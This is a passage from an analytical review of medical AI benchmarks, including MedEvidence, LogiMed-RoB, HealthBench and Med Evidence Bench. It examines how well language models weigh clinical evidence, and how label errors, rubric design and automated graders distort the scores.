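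The evidence-quality question looks like a test of weighing, but the models had no studies to weigh. They had to remember the grade or guess it from the topic. When the researchers supplied the right Cochrane abstract, accuracy on the treatment question rose above 90% for both models. That mostly shows that they can read, because the abstract contains the conclusion. Three abstracts from a PubMed search, with the original review left out, raised GPT-4o-mini to 80% and GPT-5 to 75%. (The GPT-5 figures are extrapolations from 500 questions it had previously got wrong.)

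Some labels are also doubtful. Human reviewers accepted 85% of the generated questions and answers they checked, and differed mainly over "no" and "no evidence". Two of the published examples suggest why. A non-significant result for fluoxetine in seasonal depression is labelled "no", while one for cementing shoulder implants is labelled "no evidence". GPT-5 answered "no" to the shoulder question and was marked wrong.

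In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind single sentences. Their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical model that used the language models' internal activity did better, though mostly by picking up on wording. The models' poor grades are weak evidence that they can't judge quality, because about 96% of the graded sentences came from single trials that a program had sorted into bands by estimated risk of bias. Nobody could reliably work out a trial's band from one sentence about its findings.

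### MedEvidence gives models the studies

Polzak and colleagues removed most of the need for recall by giving models the studies that the Cochrane authors had used. They built the 284 questions in four steps:

1. They selected Cochrane reviews from 2014 to 2024 that included at most 12 studies, all with at least an abstract in PubMed. They took questions from 100 of these.
2. Annotators turned statements in each review's abstract into questions comparing a treatment with a control, and recorded the GRADE certainty if the review gave one.
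3. They used the review's own analysis to find the studies behind each conclusion, and how much weight each study had.
4. They kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the total weight reported numbers for both groups and for the difference between them.

For example, suppose three trials have 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight in a meta-analysis. The question is kept if the 20% trial's abstract leaves out the outcome, but removed if the 30% trial's abstract does. Weight mostly reflects how precise a study is, so the rule ensures that a reader can find most of the numbers, but not that they can tell how well the trials were run.

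DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of the 25 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier. They were best at questions whose answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst at those whose answer was "uncertain effect". Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with the share of studies that individually pointed to the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 got 92.45% of questions right when all of the studies did and 41.21% when none did. Extra medical training didn't help, and size made little difference beyond 70 billion parameters.

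Polzak and colleagues also tried prompting models to consider each study's design, population and level of evidence. The models still did worse on weaker evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. But the prompt ranked studies mainly by design, much like the pyramid. Cochrane reviews of treatments mostly include randomised trials, so such a ranking would seldom help a model choose between the studies in a review.

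Some questions test skills other than judging the quality of evidence. One compares two ways for bystanders to give CPR. None of the three trials found a significant difference in survival, but their pooled results showed better survival with continuous chest compressions (relative risk 1.21, interval 1.01 to 1.46). A model wrongly answered "no difference" by failing to pool the results, an error that has little to do with trusting weak studies.

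### Early or delayed treatment for HIV

The clearest example of misplaced trust concerns people with HIV who have cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. Antiretroviral therapy restores their immune systems, which can then react dangerously to the remaining fungus. This reaction is called immune reconstitution inflammatory syndrome (IRIS). The question is whether starting the therapy early makes IRIS more or less likely.

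The model had two studies. It noted that one found no significant difference and the other found a significantly higher risk with early therapy, and it answered "higher". The label is "uncertain effect" because the Cochrane review reported the effect as uncertain. There were very few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people assessing IRIS, a diagnosis that can be very subjective, knew which treatment patients had received.

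Polzak and colleagues present this as a failure of scepticism, and the model's explanation supports their interpretation. The model treated the studies roughly as votes and went with the one that had a significant result, without mentioning the number of cases or the lack of blinding.

The answer itself is easier to defend. According to *Understanding Pathogenesis and Care Challenges of Immune Reconstitution Inflammatory Syndrome*, a specialist review, two pioneering studies linked early therapy to later IRIS. The link also has a plausible mechanism, since more of the fungus remains for the immune system to react to when therapy starts early. *Monocyte Phenotype and IFN-γ-Inducible Cytokine Responses* describes how three outside physicians reviewed the diagnoses in COAT, a randomised trial of this question, and graded them as definite, probable or possible. If COAT was one of the model's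 two studies, which seems likely, its diagnoses were less arbitrary than the Cochrane authors' comment might suggest.

Early therapy may well raise the risk even though the evidence is poor. A doctor could believe both, but the model had to choose between "higher" and "uncertain effect", and only one was counted as correct. The model may also have had no information about the blinding, because an abstract can easily leave it out.

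### How much of the gap is the models' fault

DeepSeek V3 scored 62%. Three outside clinicians each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question, and averaged 72%. The best of them scored 75%, but with only 20 questions, that score is compatible with a true accuracy from about 53% to 89%, so the comparison can't establish that clinicians are better than DeepSeek V3. It suggests, though, that much of the model's shortfall from a perfect score would remain if a competent person took the test under the same conditions, whereas the Cochrane reviewers had months and the full papers.

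Missing information probably explains some of the errors. Only 114 of the 329 articles came with their full text. When the researchers withheld those texts and supplied only abstracts, the best models usually did worse, with DeepSeek R1 losing about 5 points. Many weak models improved, apparently because they handled long articles poorly. Nobody has tested the models with the other 215 full texts.

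One question is whether methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The abstract of the only study reports a significant improvement on the drug and a non-significant one on placebo. Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups directly and found no difference. A careful reader would notice that the abstract lacks this comparison, but couldn't make it from the abstract, which gives no figures for the placebo group.

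The labels are another source of error. The three annotators had only one to five years of graduate education, but the Cochrane authors had already made the medical judgements. The rules for converting those judgements into labels matter more, because a model can lose points under them for being sceptical. If a review stated that a treatment "may reduce" a risk, the label is "lower", even though that is GRADE's wording for low certainty. If it reported "no significant difference", the label is "no difference", which treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there is none.

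This may have happened to DeepSeek V3 on the question about closing a hole in the heart to prevent strokes. It answered "uncertain effect" because one of the three trials had found a benefit in some analyses but not in its main one (p = 0.08). The benchmark's label was "no difference". The better models often confused these two answers, and some of that confusion may come from flaws in the benchmark.

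The result about agreement among sources is partly circular because Polzak and colleagues measured agreement by giving DeepSeek V3 one study at a time and checking whether its answer matched the label. "Full agreement" means that DeepSeek V3 could get the answer from each study alone, so its 92% accuracy on those questions is unsurprising. When a question has only one study, the agreement test is almost identical to the benchmark question. Two clinicians who repeated the exercise on 50 questions each agreed with DeepSeek V3's yes-or-no verdicts 74% of the time. The other models also did better when the sources agreed, so the pattern is probably real but exaggerated in DeepSeek V3's own results.

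The finding that accuracy rises with the certainty of the evidence has a similar weakness. Questions labeled "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" cluster at the low levels of certainty, and models are less accurate on them. The rise may therefore partly reflect which answers the models tend to give.

Some failures are clearly the models' own. One question compares daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 with ten days of isolation at home. The Cochrane review found the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. All the models got the question wrong even though the full paper was available. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", using figures for infections with symptoms when the question was about all infections.

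MedEvidence therefore gives fairly good evidence that these models neglected flaws in studies, but not that this neglect lowered their scores by 38 points. To measure the effect on scores, someone would have to change the studies' flaws while keeping their results the same.

### Checking how a model judges bias

Developers could instead have physicians judge whether a model's reasoning used the evidence properly, but physicians disagree about this too. When Zhao and colleagues had three physicians grade answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the physicians' agreement (kappa) was 0.64 to 0.81 on whether an answer matched the right evidence, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether it applied the evidence correctly.

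*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking models' reasoning against fixed rules. Its benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, has 14,820 queries about 860 randomised trials. Most of the queries follow RoB 2.0, Cochrane's current tool for judging risk of bias. A reviewer using the tool answers 22 questions about a trial, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed rating for each of five domains of bias, and the worst of these generally becomes the overall rating.

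The benchmark has four consistency checks:

- *Atomic consistency*: The model skips questions that don't apply and answers those that do. If neither patients nor staff knew the treatments, for example, there is no need to ask whether that knowledge changed anyone's care.
- *Domain consistency*: The model's rating for each domain matches the rating that the rules produce from its own answers.
- *Aggregation consistency*: The overall rating matches the worst domain.
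- *Evidential faithfulness*: The model's rating rests on the same passage that an expert quoted. This check uses 1,048 queries built on the older RoB 1.0 tool.

A plain accuracy score only shows whether the model's final rating matches the expert's. A model that rates a trial "high risk" after answering every specific question as if the trial were flawless may still be scored as correct. The consistency checks reveal this contradiction and the step at which it arose.

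Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models, scored 98.88% on atomic consistency, 87.61% on domain consistency and 99.64% on aggregation, but it was consistent from start to finish in only 45.13% of cases. Most of this drop is arithmetic, because a case passes only if all five domain ratings match, though Huang, Tang and colleagues call it a catastrophic compounding of errors. Multiplying Gemini's five domain scores gives about 47%, and most of the loss comes from one domain, departures from the intended treatment, where it scored 58%. Without that domain, the product would be about 81%.

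A model can also be consistent but inaccurate if it misreads a trial and then follows the rules perfectly. Conversely, a model would fail the aggregation check if it gave a worse overall rating because several domains raised concerns, even though the official tool allows reviewers to do this.

To test evidential faithfulness, the researchers looked at cases in which the model had found nearly the same passage as the expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong rating in 18.63% of these cases, and the rate was as high as 40.05% for Baichuan M2, a medical model. These errors are the benchmark's most direct signs of bad reasoning by the models, but the expert's rating is open to dispute. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) cites a study that found low reliability between reviewers using a risk-of-bias tool, even when they worked in pairs. The quoted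 passage may also be too short to justify the rating. When one model received only the experts' passages, its accuracy was 61%, about three points lower than with more context.

The reported rate of blind guesses seems much less trustworthy. The researchers count a rating as a blind guess if it is right but the model's passage doesn't match the expert's, and between 32% and 48% of all ratings were blind guesses. A match requires a word overlap of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical wording. If an expert quotes one sentence and the model quotes that sentence plus another of the same length, the overlap is about 0.5, so a right answer counts as a blind guess. With a threshold of 0.1, Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 3.1%.

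The most useful result may be that accuracy improved by 2 to 24%, depending on the model, when the researchers applied the official rules to the models' answers instead of accepting the models' direct ratings. Developers of review software could have the model answer the specific questions and use ordinary code to turn those answers into a rating.

### Overstated abstracts

A model can correctly identify bias in a study and still not account for it when weighing the evidence. Abstracts are useful for testing this because researchers often describe disappointing results too favourably in them, a practice known as spin. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that manual checks found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that did not confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research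 findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used a language model to rate the strength of claims in full papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. This matters for MedEvidence because most of its sources are abstracts.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on 30 pairs of abstracts from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and researchers had rewritten the other to remove it. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. In an earlier study with the same abstracts, cancer experts had rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. All 22 models showed a bigger difference.

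The models could often spot spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it correctly 97% of the time, but the average across models was only 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the models that spotted spin well were more swayed by it than the experts. Spin also remained when models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models then rated the treatments about 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, on average, when the summary came from an abstract with spin.

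These pairs come close to the two-version design, but the versions don't always contain the same facts. For one breast cancer trial, both versions report that responses lasted significantly longer on the new treatment, but only the one with spin gives the medians (19.0 months against 10.8). The researchers' rewrite also omits the share of patients whose cancer shrank or stayed stable (42.2% against 36.1%) and adds the death rates. A careful reader might therefore rate the treatment slightly higher after reading the version with spin. The rewrite also concludes that the treatment "was not more effective", although the confidence interval allowed for a useful benefit. But the experts read the same pairs, so the missing facts can't easily explain why the models' ratings moved further than the experts' did. Models may simply use more of a ten-point scale than people do.

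The models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect of spin, so a product's score may depend on its prompts as well as its model.

False evidence is a harder test. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models write conclusions from the studies behind 81 meta-analyses. With correct evidence, the best score was 3.17 out of 5. When the evidence contained factual errors, every model built them into a fluent but false conclusion. The instructions could be partly responsible, because a model told to summarise studies may treat them as genuine.

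### Counting one trial twice

Researchers often publish several papers about one trial. A reader who treats each paper as a separate study will give that trial too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 and four smaller models make this mistake.

One of the claims the researchers used is that erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. They first gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then offered two more papers: a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. GPT-5.5 correctly identified ARISE as the independent study in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, the researchers added only the later STRIVE paper and asked for an overall judgement of the evidence. GPT-5.5 marked that paper as independent support in all five attempts. It did the same with an asthma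 drug and a kidney disease drug.

The claim stays the same and only the source of the added paper changes, so the test measures little besides how a model weighs evidence. It is also very small. There were three original drug comparisons and two later ones that tested this directly, and repeated attempts on the same claim don't add new cases. The mistake was in a field for independent support, and the claim about erenumab still had good evidence behind it. The same mistake would matter more for a supplement whose evidence was one flawed trial and six papers about that trial.

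On the two later comparisons, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to the separate trial. The instruction had mixed results with the smaller models. GPT-5.5 would have had a perfect score on the original comparisons if the researchers had asked only which papers came from the same trial.

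## How expert-curated answers are made

The tests in the last section compared models' answers with existing ones, mostly from Cochrane reviews. Many questions have no existing answer. For example, no review establishes whether a particular 52-year-old man with slightly raised blood sugar should cut his calories. For these questions, a benchmark's developers have to ask experts, and any mistake the experts make goes into the gold standard.

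Developers have curated answers in very different ways. Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, invented 25 people who ask about ways to stay healthy for longer, and had four experts check the answers. OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test. Zhao and colleagues had only 14 clinicians for Med Evidence Bench, but tied every medical claim in their criteria to a passage in a source.

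| | Longevity benchmark | HealthBench | Med Evidence Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | One drafter, four reviewers | 262 physicians | 14 clinicians |
| Items | 25 profiles, varied to make 1,000 cases | 5,000 conversations | 1,536 questions and cases |
| Right answer | Yes or no, with an expert's commentary and keywords | Over 48,000 weighted criteria | 6,411 weighted criteria |
| Automated grader | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-120b |
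| Check on the grader | One person, 1,000 judgements | 60,896 physicians' grades on 34 shared criteria | Three physicians, 1,296 criteria |

### Sources and criteria

The experts need a rule about which sources they may rely on. Otherwise they may write from memory or cite whichever paper they know. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents and excluded unvetted material from the open web. They gave priority to current guidelines and regulators' safety documents, followed by peer-reviewed consensus statements and then textbooks and hospital procedures. They recorded the certainty of the evidence separately from the type of document, which seems wise because an up-to-date national guideline can contain recommendations based on very little evidence.

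Jarchow and colleagues instead included only treatments with enough evidence for an expert to form an opinion, and excluded any with only preliminary evidence. Even so, six of the 25 profiles are about supplements or drugs, including fisetin, epicatechin and rapamycin. The human evidence that rapamycin extends healthy life is of very low certainty, so they can't have applied the rule very strictly.

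Next, someone has to turn the source into a criterion that someone who didn't write it could check. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes instructions for writing criteria about patient records, one of which recommends "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" over "mentions the creatinine value", because an answer with the wrong value would satisfy the second. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that is too vague, because the grader has to decide what counts as overstating.

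That example is awkward for treatment claims because matching the wording to the evidence is a large part of a good answer. Zhao and colleagues addressed this with criteria that distinguish between phrases such as "suggestive of", "highly suspicious for" and "diagnostic of", based on the certainty of the evidence. They also split compound judgements into separate criteria and didn't score the same medical claim twice in one item.

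HealthBench shows what can happen without such rules. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of its conversations for Japan and examined the criteria one by one. They found duplicates, and a rubric that both awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for it. They attributed such contradictions to several physicians writing criteria for the same conversation without anyone reconciling them.

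### The right specialty and the right country

A cardiologist who writes a question about epilepsy drugs may rely on what was standard practice when they were in medical school. The usual remedy is to give each item to a specialist in its field, but this takes more specialists than most projects have. The 14 clinicians who worked on Med Evidence Bench come from ten specialties, but its guideline questions cover 15, so some of them probably wrote or checked questions outside their own field.

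Experts also need to know the local health system. One HealthBench conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain, and its rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian number. Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation and rubric into Japanese and collected 54 replies from 18 models. None met this criterion, because they gave the Japanese number, 119, or no number. After physicians adapted the rubric to Japan, 48 of the 54 replies met it. One reply from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one.

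Across all 79 conversations, the 18 models ranked in much the same order under either rubric, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have had little reason to suspect that the translated rubric was penalising good advice.

### Approving an answer and giving one

In independent double labelling, two experts answer the same item without seeing each other's work. If they agree, the label probably doesn't depend on one person's habits or a momentary lapse in attention. Because double labelling is expensive, many developers instead have one person draft the answer and others review it.

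Jarchow drafted all 25 profiles and their answers. The four experts first reviewed parts of the set independently, then revised the whole set, and reviewed it again after Jarchow and colleagues rephrased the profiles. Three rounds should catch most obvious errors, but a reviewer may accept a plausible draft answer even if they would have written a different one themselves.

In a study by Hisada and colleagues, GPT-5.5 drafted most of the Japanese criteria, and a specialist accepted, rewrote or rejected each one. Two other physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who or what had written them, and both approved 93.6% of the criteria. In the same sitting, they also judged whether a model's reply met each criterion. They had no draft judgments to approve for this task, and they agreed with each other only about 76% of the time (kappa 0.51). The tasks are different, so the figures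 aren't strictly comparable, but a high approval rate doesn't mean that experts would have reached the same answers by themselves. The same caution applies to *LiveMedBench* (2026), whose two physicians approved at least 98% of the case material that its developers had extracted from online consultations.

When experts disagree, a majority vote can overrule the one person who has read the latest trial. Zhao and colleagues sent disputed criteria to two reviewers whose only role was to adjudicate. They also had all the physicians declare any ties to the tested models or to the organisations that write guidelines, and excluded anyone with a direct conflict from the final decision.

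### Tracing an answer to its source

Most rubrics don't include reasons for their criteria. If a criterion awards 5 points for recommending a certain test, a user who disagrees can't tell whether the physician who wrote it was following a guideline or just a preference. In Med Evidence Bench, each criterion that contains a medical claim links to a record of the source, its version and the passage that supports the claim. The record also lists details such as the population, the test, the unit of measurement and the threshold.

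A citation can be accurate but not apply to the patient. For example, a threshold for adults may not apply to a child, and a limit for one laboratory method may not suit another. Zhao and colleagues had a program compare each case with its sources and mark every criterion as verified, lacking evidence or citing a source that doesn't fit the case. The physicians checked each finding, revised the material and resubmitted it until every criterion had a source that fit the case.

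The program and the grader that later scored the answers both used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. If that model gets a medical rule wrong, it could miss a faulty criterion and then misapply that criterion in grading. Physicians made the final decisions about criteria, which reduces the risk.

An audit by people outside the project can catch problems that its own reviewers take for granted. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial version of this for a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases. A physician other than its author reviewed each case, and senior clinicians then audited about 20% of the cases that remained after screening. Hisada and colleagues unintentionally gave HealthBench a small outside audit when they adapted it. More than a third of the problems they corrected had been in the original rubrics, including truncated sentences and a criterion that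 took away 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. Outsiders can't yet audit Med Evidence Bench as thoroughly, because its public site offers a leaderboard and a description of the benchmark but doesn't let them see the links.

Versioning means recording which edition of a source each answer depends on and which edition of the benchmark produced each score. When a guideline changes, the developers can find the affected criteria without rereading all 6,411. Zhao and colleagues designed their records to allow this but have not yet tested the process on successive versions.

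### A thousand cases from 25 people

Each of Jarchow's 25 profiles consists of some background, personal details and test results, and a question. In the first, a 52-year-old man with a body mass index of 27.5 says that his wife wants him to lose weight and asks whether he should try eating less. The expected answer is yes. Each profile has eight versions, because the background can be short or long, the details can be a list or a paragraph, and an irrelevant remark, in this case about the man's blood type, can be included or left out. With five sets of instructions to the model, this makes 8 × 5 × 25 = 1,000 cases.

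Seven models answered every case eight times, four with extracts from research papers and four without, which gave 56,000 responses. GPT-4o mini then judged each response on correctness, comprehensiveness, usefulness, explainability and safety.

The requirements come from a list of eight that Fuellen and colleagues had proposed. In their supplement, Jarchow and colleagues explain that they left out causal mechanisms, standardised analysis, long-term data and known mechanisms of ageing because they expected only weak effects. Leaving out known mechanisms of ageing probably did no harm. The loss of causal mechanisms matters more, because that was the requirement that called for evidence from randomised trials. However, they define a correct statement as one that medical evidence supports, and their example of an error is recommending 250 mg of spermidine a day when the evidence-based dose is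 2 to 10 mg.

These variations are a good test of whether a model changes its advice when someone rewords the question. Jarchow and colleagues found that most models coped well with irrelevant remarks, and that mentioning the five requirements in the instructions improved the middling models. GPT-4o, the best of the models they tested in 2025, scored 0.73 for correctness and 0.85 for comprehensiveness without the extracts.

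The variations say much less about whether a model gives good advice on longevity treatments in general. Forty versions of the same man contain one medical problem. If a model's results on versions of the same profile have a correlation of *r*, the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = 1,000 / (1 + 39*r*)

If 1,000 cases consist of 40 versions of each of 25 original cases, and results on versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 49. If a model always gets either all 40 versions right or all 40 wrong, the effective sample size is 25. A score of 72% would be compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 69% to 75% on 1,000 independent cases, but about 52% to 86% on 25. A single wrong label among the 25 would also affect 40 cases and could shift a model's score by 4 points.

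Some of the reported statistics are weak because they rest on very few profiles. Jarchow and colleagues found that every model did better on the profiles of people over 60 (P < 0.001). But there are only seven such people, and their diseases differ from those of the younger people. Jarchow and colleagues note that this may explain much of the difference. The small P value can't rule that out, because it comes from counting the same seven people many times. Only two profiles involve rapamycin, too few to show how well a model advises on the drug.

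### HealthBench and HealthBench Professional

Each of HealthBench's 5,000 items is a separate conversation that ends with a user message, and the model writes the next reply. The rubrics can add or subtract points. In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes is nervous about starting insulin. A reply gets 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and loses 8 if it makes up clinical information.

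Only a third of the criteria concern accuracy, while 39% concern completeness, 16% concern context, such as asking for missing details, and the rest concern communication and following instructions. A model could therefore score considerably higher by being more thorough, even if its claims about treatments were no more accurate. Inspect Evals' version makes it possible to look at the accuracy part of the score separately, which is a better guide to accuracy than the overall score.

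HealthBench's consensus subset contains 3,671 of its conversations and uses 34 shared criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. Keeping only the points of agreement should make the labels less noisy, and it takes less work than adjudicating disagreements. But the points on which physicians agree, such as sending someone with a possible emergency to hospital, may also be the easier ones. Like the rest of HealthBench, the subset records physicians' judgement and does not link each criterion to published evidence.

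OpenAI's HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and uses real conversations between clinicians and a model. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases with physician-developed rubrics and a score that adjusts for the length of the reply. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, counted an average of 2.16 criteria per question in HealthBench Professional, compared with 11.45 in their sample from HealthBench. With fewer criteria, physicians can check each one more carefully, but most of what a reply says will not affect its score.

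### Guideline recall and laboratory reports

Med Evidence Bench has three levels. The first is 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends. The second is 852 short scenarios that include a clinical question and the facts needed to answer it. The third is 365 real laboratory reports, with patients' identities removed, in which the model must identify the problem itself.

A model's score is the share of available points it earns, but an item counts as zero if the answer contains any error from a list of dangerous errors. Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, most released between February and September 2026. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 on the guideline questions, from 0.292 to 0.658 on the scenarios, and from 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory reports.

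The scores for each stage of the laboratory cases suggest something more complicated than models knowing the guidelines but being unable to use them. The last two columns show how well the automated grader and individual physicians agreed with a panel's verdicts on whether answers met the criteria.

| Stage | Average score of the ten systems | Grader's macro-F1 | Physicians' average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
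| Finding the relevant results | 0.770 | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Calculating scores and indices | 0.392 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching the case to evidence | 0.165 | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying the evidence | 0.366 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Avoiding dangerous errors | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.930 |

All ten systems scored higher on applying evidence than on finding it, which is surprising if applying evidence depends on finding it first. The scoring criteria probably explain this. To earn points for finding evidence, an answer had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore use the right rule, reach the right conclusion and still lose these points.

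Zhao and colleagues defend requiring named sources because clinicians can use them to check the advice. That is a good reason to want sources, but a weak reason to mark down models that weren't asked for them. A simple test would be to ask for sources in the prompt and see how much scores rise. Answers based on equivalent international guidelines may also have lost points, since nearly all the sources were Chinese.

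The low scores for recommendations are harder to dismiss, since any useful interpretation of a worrying report should include next steps. On laboratory reports, even the best system earned less than half the points overall. But the drop from 0.99 to 0.4 doesn't measure the gap between having knowledge and applying it, because multiple-choice scores and rubric scores are on different scales.

### What an automated grader adds to label error

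No team of physicians could read 56,000 responses, so a language model usually does the grading. A verdict can then be wrong because the criterion is wrong or because the grader has misapplied it. If a share *l* of the criteria are wrong and the grader independently errs on a share *g*, the share of wrong verdicts is:

*l*(1 − *g*) + *g*(1 − *l*)

With 5% of criteria wrong and a grader that errs 5.5% of the time, about 10% of the verdicts will be wrong.

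Grader errors matter most for criteria that few answers meet. If a model meets 10 of 100 criteria and the grader errs 5% of the time in either direction, the grader will miss about half a criterion that the model met and credit it with 4.5 that it didn't, so the score will be 14 instead of 10. Evidence matching in Med Evidence Bench is close to this situation. The grader agreed with the physicians on 95.6% of the 318 criteria that Zhao and colleagues checked, but their figures imply that the grader and physicians agreed that only 34 criteria were met and disagreed on 14.

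Random grading errors, like random label errors, shrink the gaps between models' scores. When Inspect Evals reran HealthBench with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the grader, the results looked largely consistent with this effect.

| Model | Published score | Score with GPT-4o mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
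| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The models' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 0.44 to about 0.29. The comparison is imperfect because the last four models answered only 250 of the conversations and Google had replaced the original version of Gemini. Still, a reader who compared scores from different graders could easily misjudge a model by several points. Warner and colleagues also switched HealthBench's grader from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive.

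A grader may also err consistently in one direction. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as their main grader partly because it was stricter than the model they had trained on physicians' verdicts. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer graders can correct poor reference answers. A right answer can then get credit even when the reference is wrong, but the score partly reflects the grader's own judgment, and finding out how much requires checking individual verdicts.

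### Checking the grader

Developers usually check a grader by having people judge a sample of the same answers.

| Benchmark | Grader compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity benchmark | The person who drafted the items | Kappa 0.63 (safety) to 0.81 (correctness) |
| Med Evidence Bench | Majority of three physicians | Macro-F1 0.930, kappa 0.86 |
| JHealthBench-L | Physicians' verdicts after adjudication | F1 0.851, kappa 0.70 |
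| LiveMedBench | Two physicians | Macro-F1 0.76 |

The check on the longevity benchmark is the weakest. Jarchow judged the sampled answers blind, but had also written the commentary that the grader, GPT-4o mini, used. High agreement may therefore mainly show that GPT-4o mini can follow Jarchow's commentary, and another doctor might have disagreed with both of them. GPT-4o mini was also one of the seven models under test, so it graded some of its own answers. Fuellen and colleagues had already called it "inherently circular" to have language models judge one another. Giving the grader an expert's answer partly solves this problem for correctness. It helps less with usefulness or explainability, which have no answer that the grader can look up.

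HealthBench has far more data for checking graders. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, describes a file of 29,511 responses with 60,896 grades from physicians. All of these grades are for the 34 consensus criteria, but 85% of the criteria used to grade the search summaries were specific to one conversation. A grader that applies the consensus criteria well, such as whether a response advises calling an ambulance, may not be as good at applying specific ones, such as whether a dose is correct.

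Zhao and colleagues checked the grader against physicians who had not helped write the rubrics and did not see the grader's verdicts. They compared each physician with the other two, and brought in a fourth physician when those two disagreed. The physicians averaged a macro-F1 of 0.904 by this measure, so the grader did about as well as a physician would. The grader was least reliable on applying evidence, where the physicians also agreed least. The panel's verdict is doubtful for that stage, so a grader that matches it may not be correct.

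The sample also included answers from only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only about laboratory reports. Nobody checked the grader on the written scenarios, which supply 49% of the available points.

In the study by Hisada and colleagues, all nine graders scored higher than the physicians, whose F1 was 0.756, but this is not evidence that the graders were more accurate. The physicians' score came from comparing one physician with another, while the graders were compared with verdicts that the team had already discussed and corrected. Two people who each make some mistakes will agree with each other less often than either would with a corrected answer. Larger or newer models weren't necessarily better graders. The best was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last.

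Even the best grader's score for a single conversation was off by an average of 0.144, where 1 is a perfect score. When Hisada and colleagues had it regrade the same replies against the same criteria, it changed 7.3% of its verdicts. These errors partly average out over many conversations, but a developer shouldn't rely much on a model's score for a single one.

Despite these problems, grading with a rubric is usually better than grading without one. In *LiveMedBench*, the rubric grader's scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave an overall judgement without a rubric.

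### Errors that no criterion mentions

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. Farrow and colleagues tested this by having another model insert one error into each of a set of replies from OpenAI's o3, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a missed contraindication. They then graded the original and altered replies against the benchmark's rubric. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of these pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

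The most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues gave each pair 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the version with the error scored higher, so guessing would average 0.5. The average was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has shorter rubrics. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics missed most often, although the reviewers were certain these errors mattered. Two other graders also produced mostly ties on HealthBench, so the main problem seems to be the rubrics.

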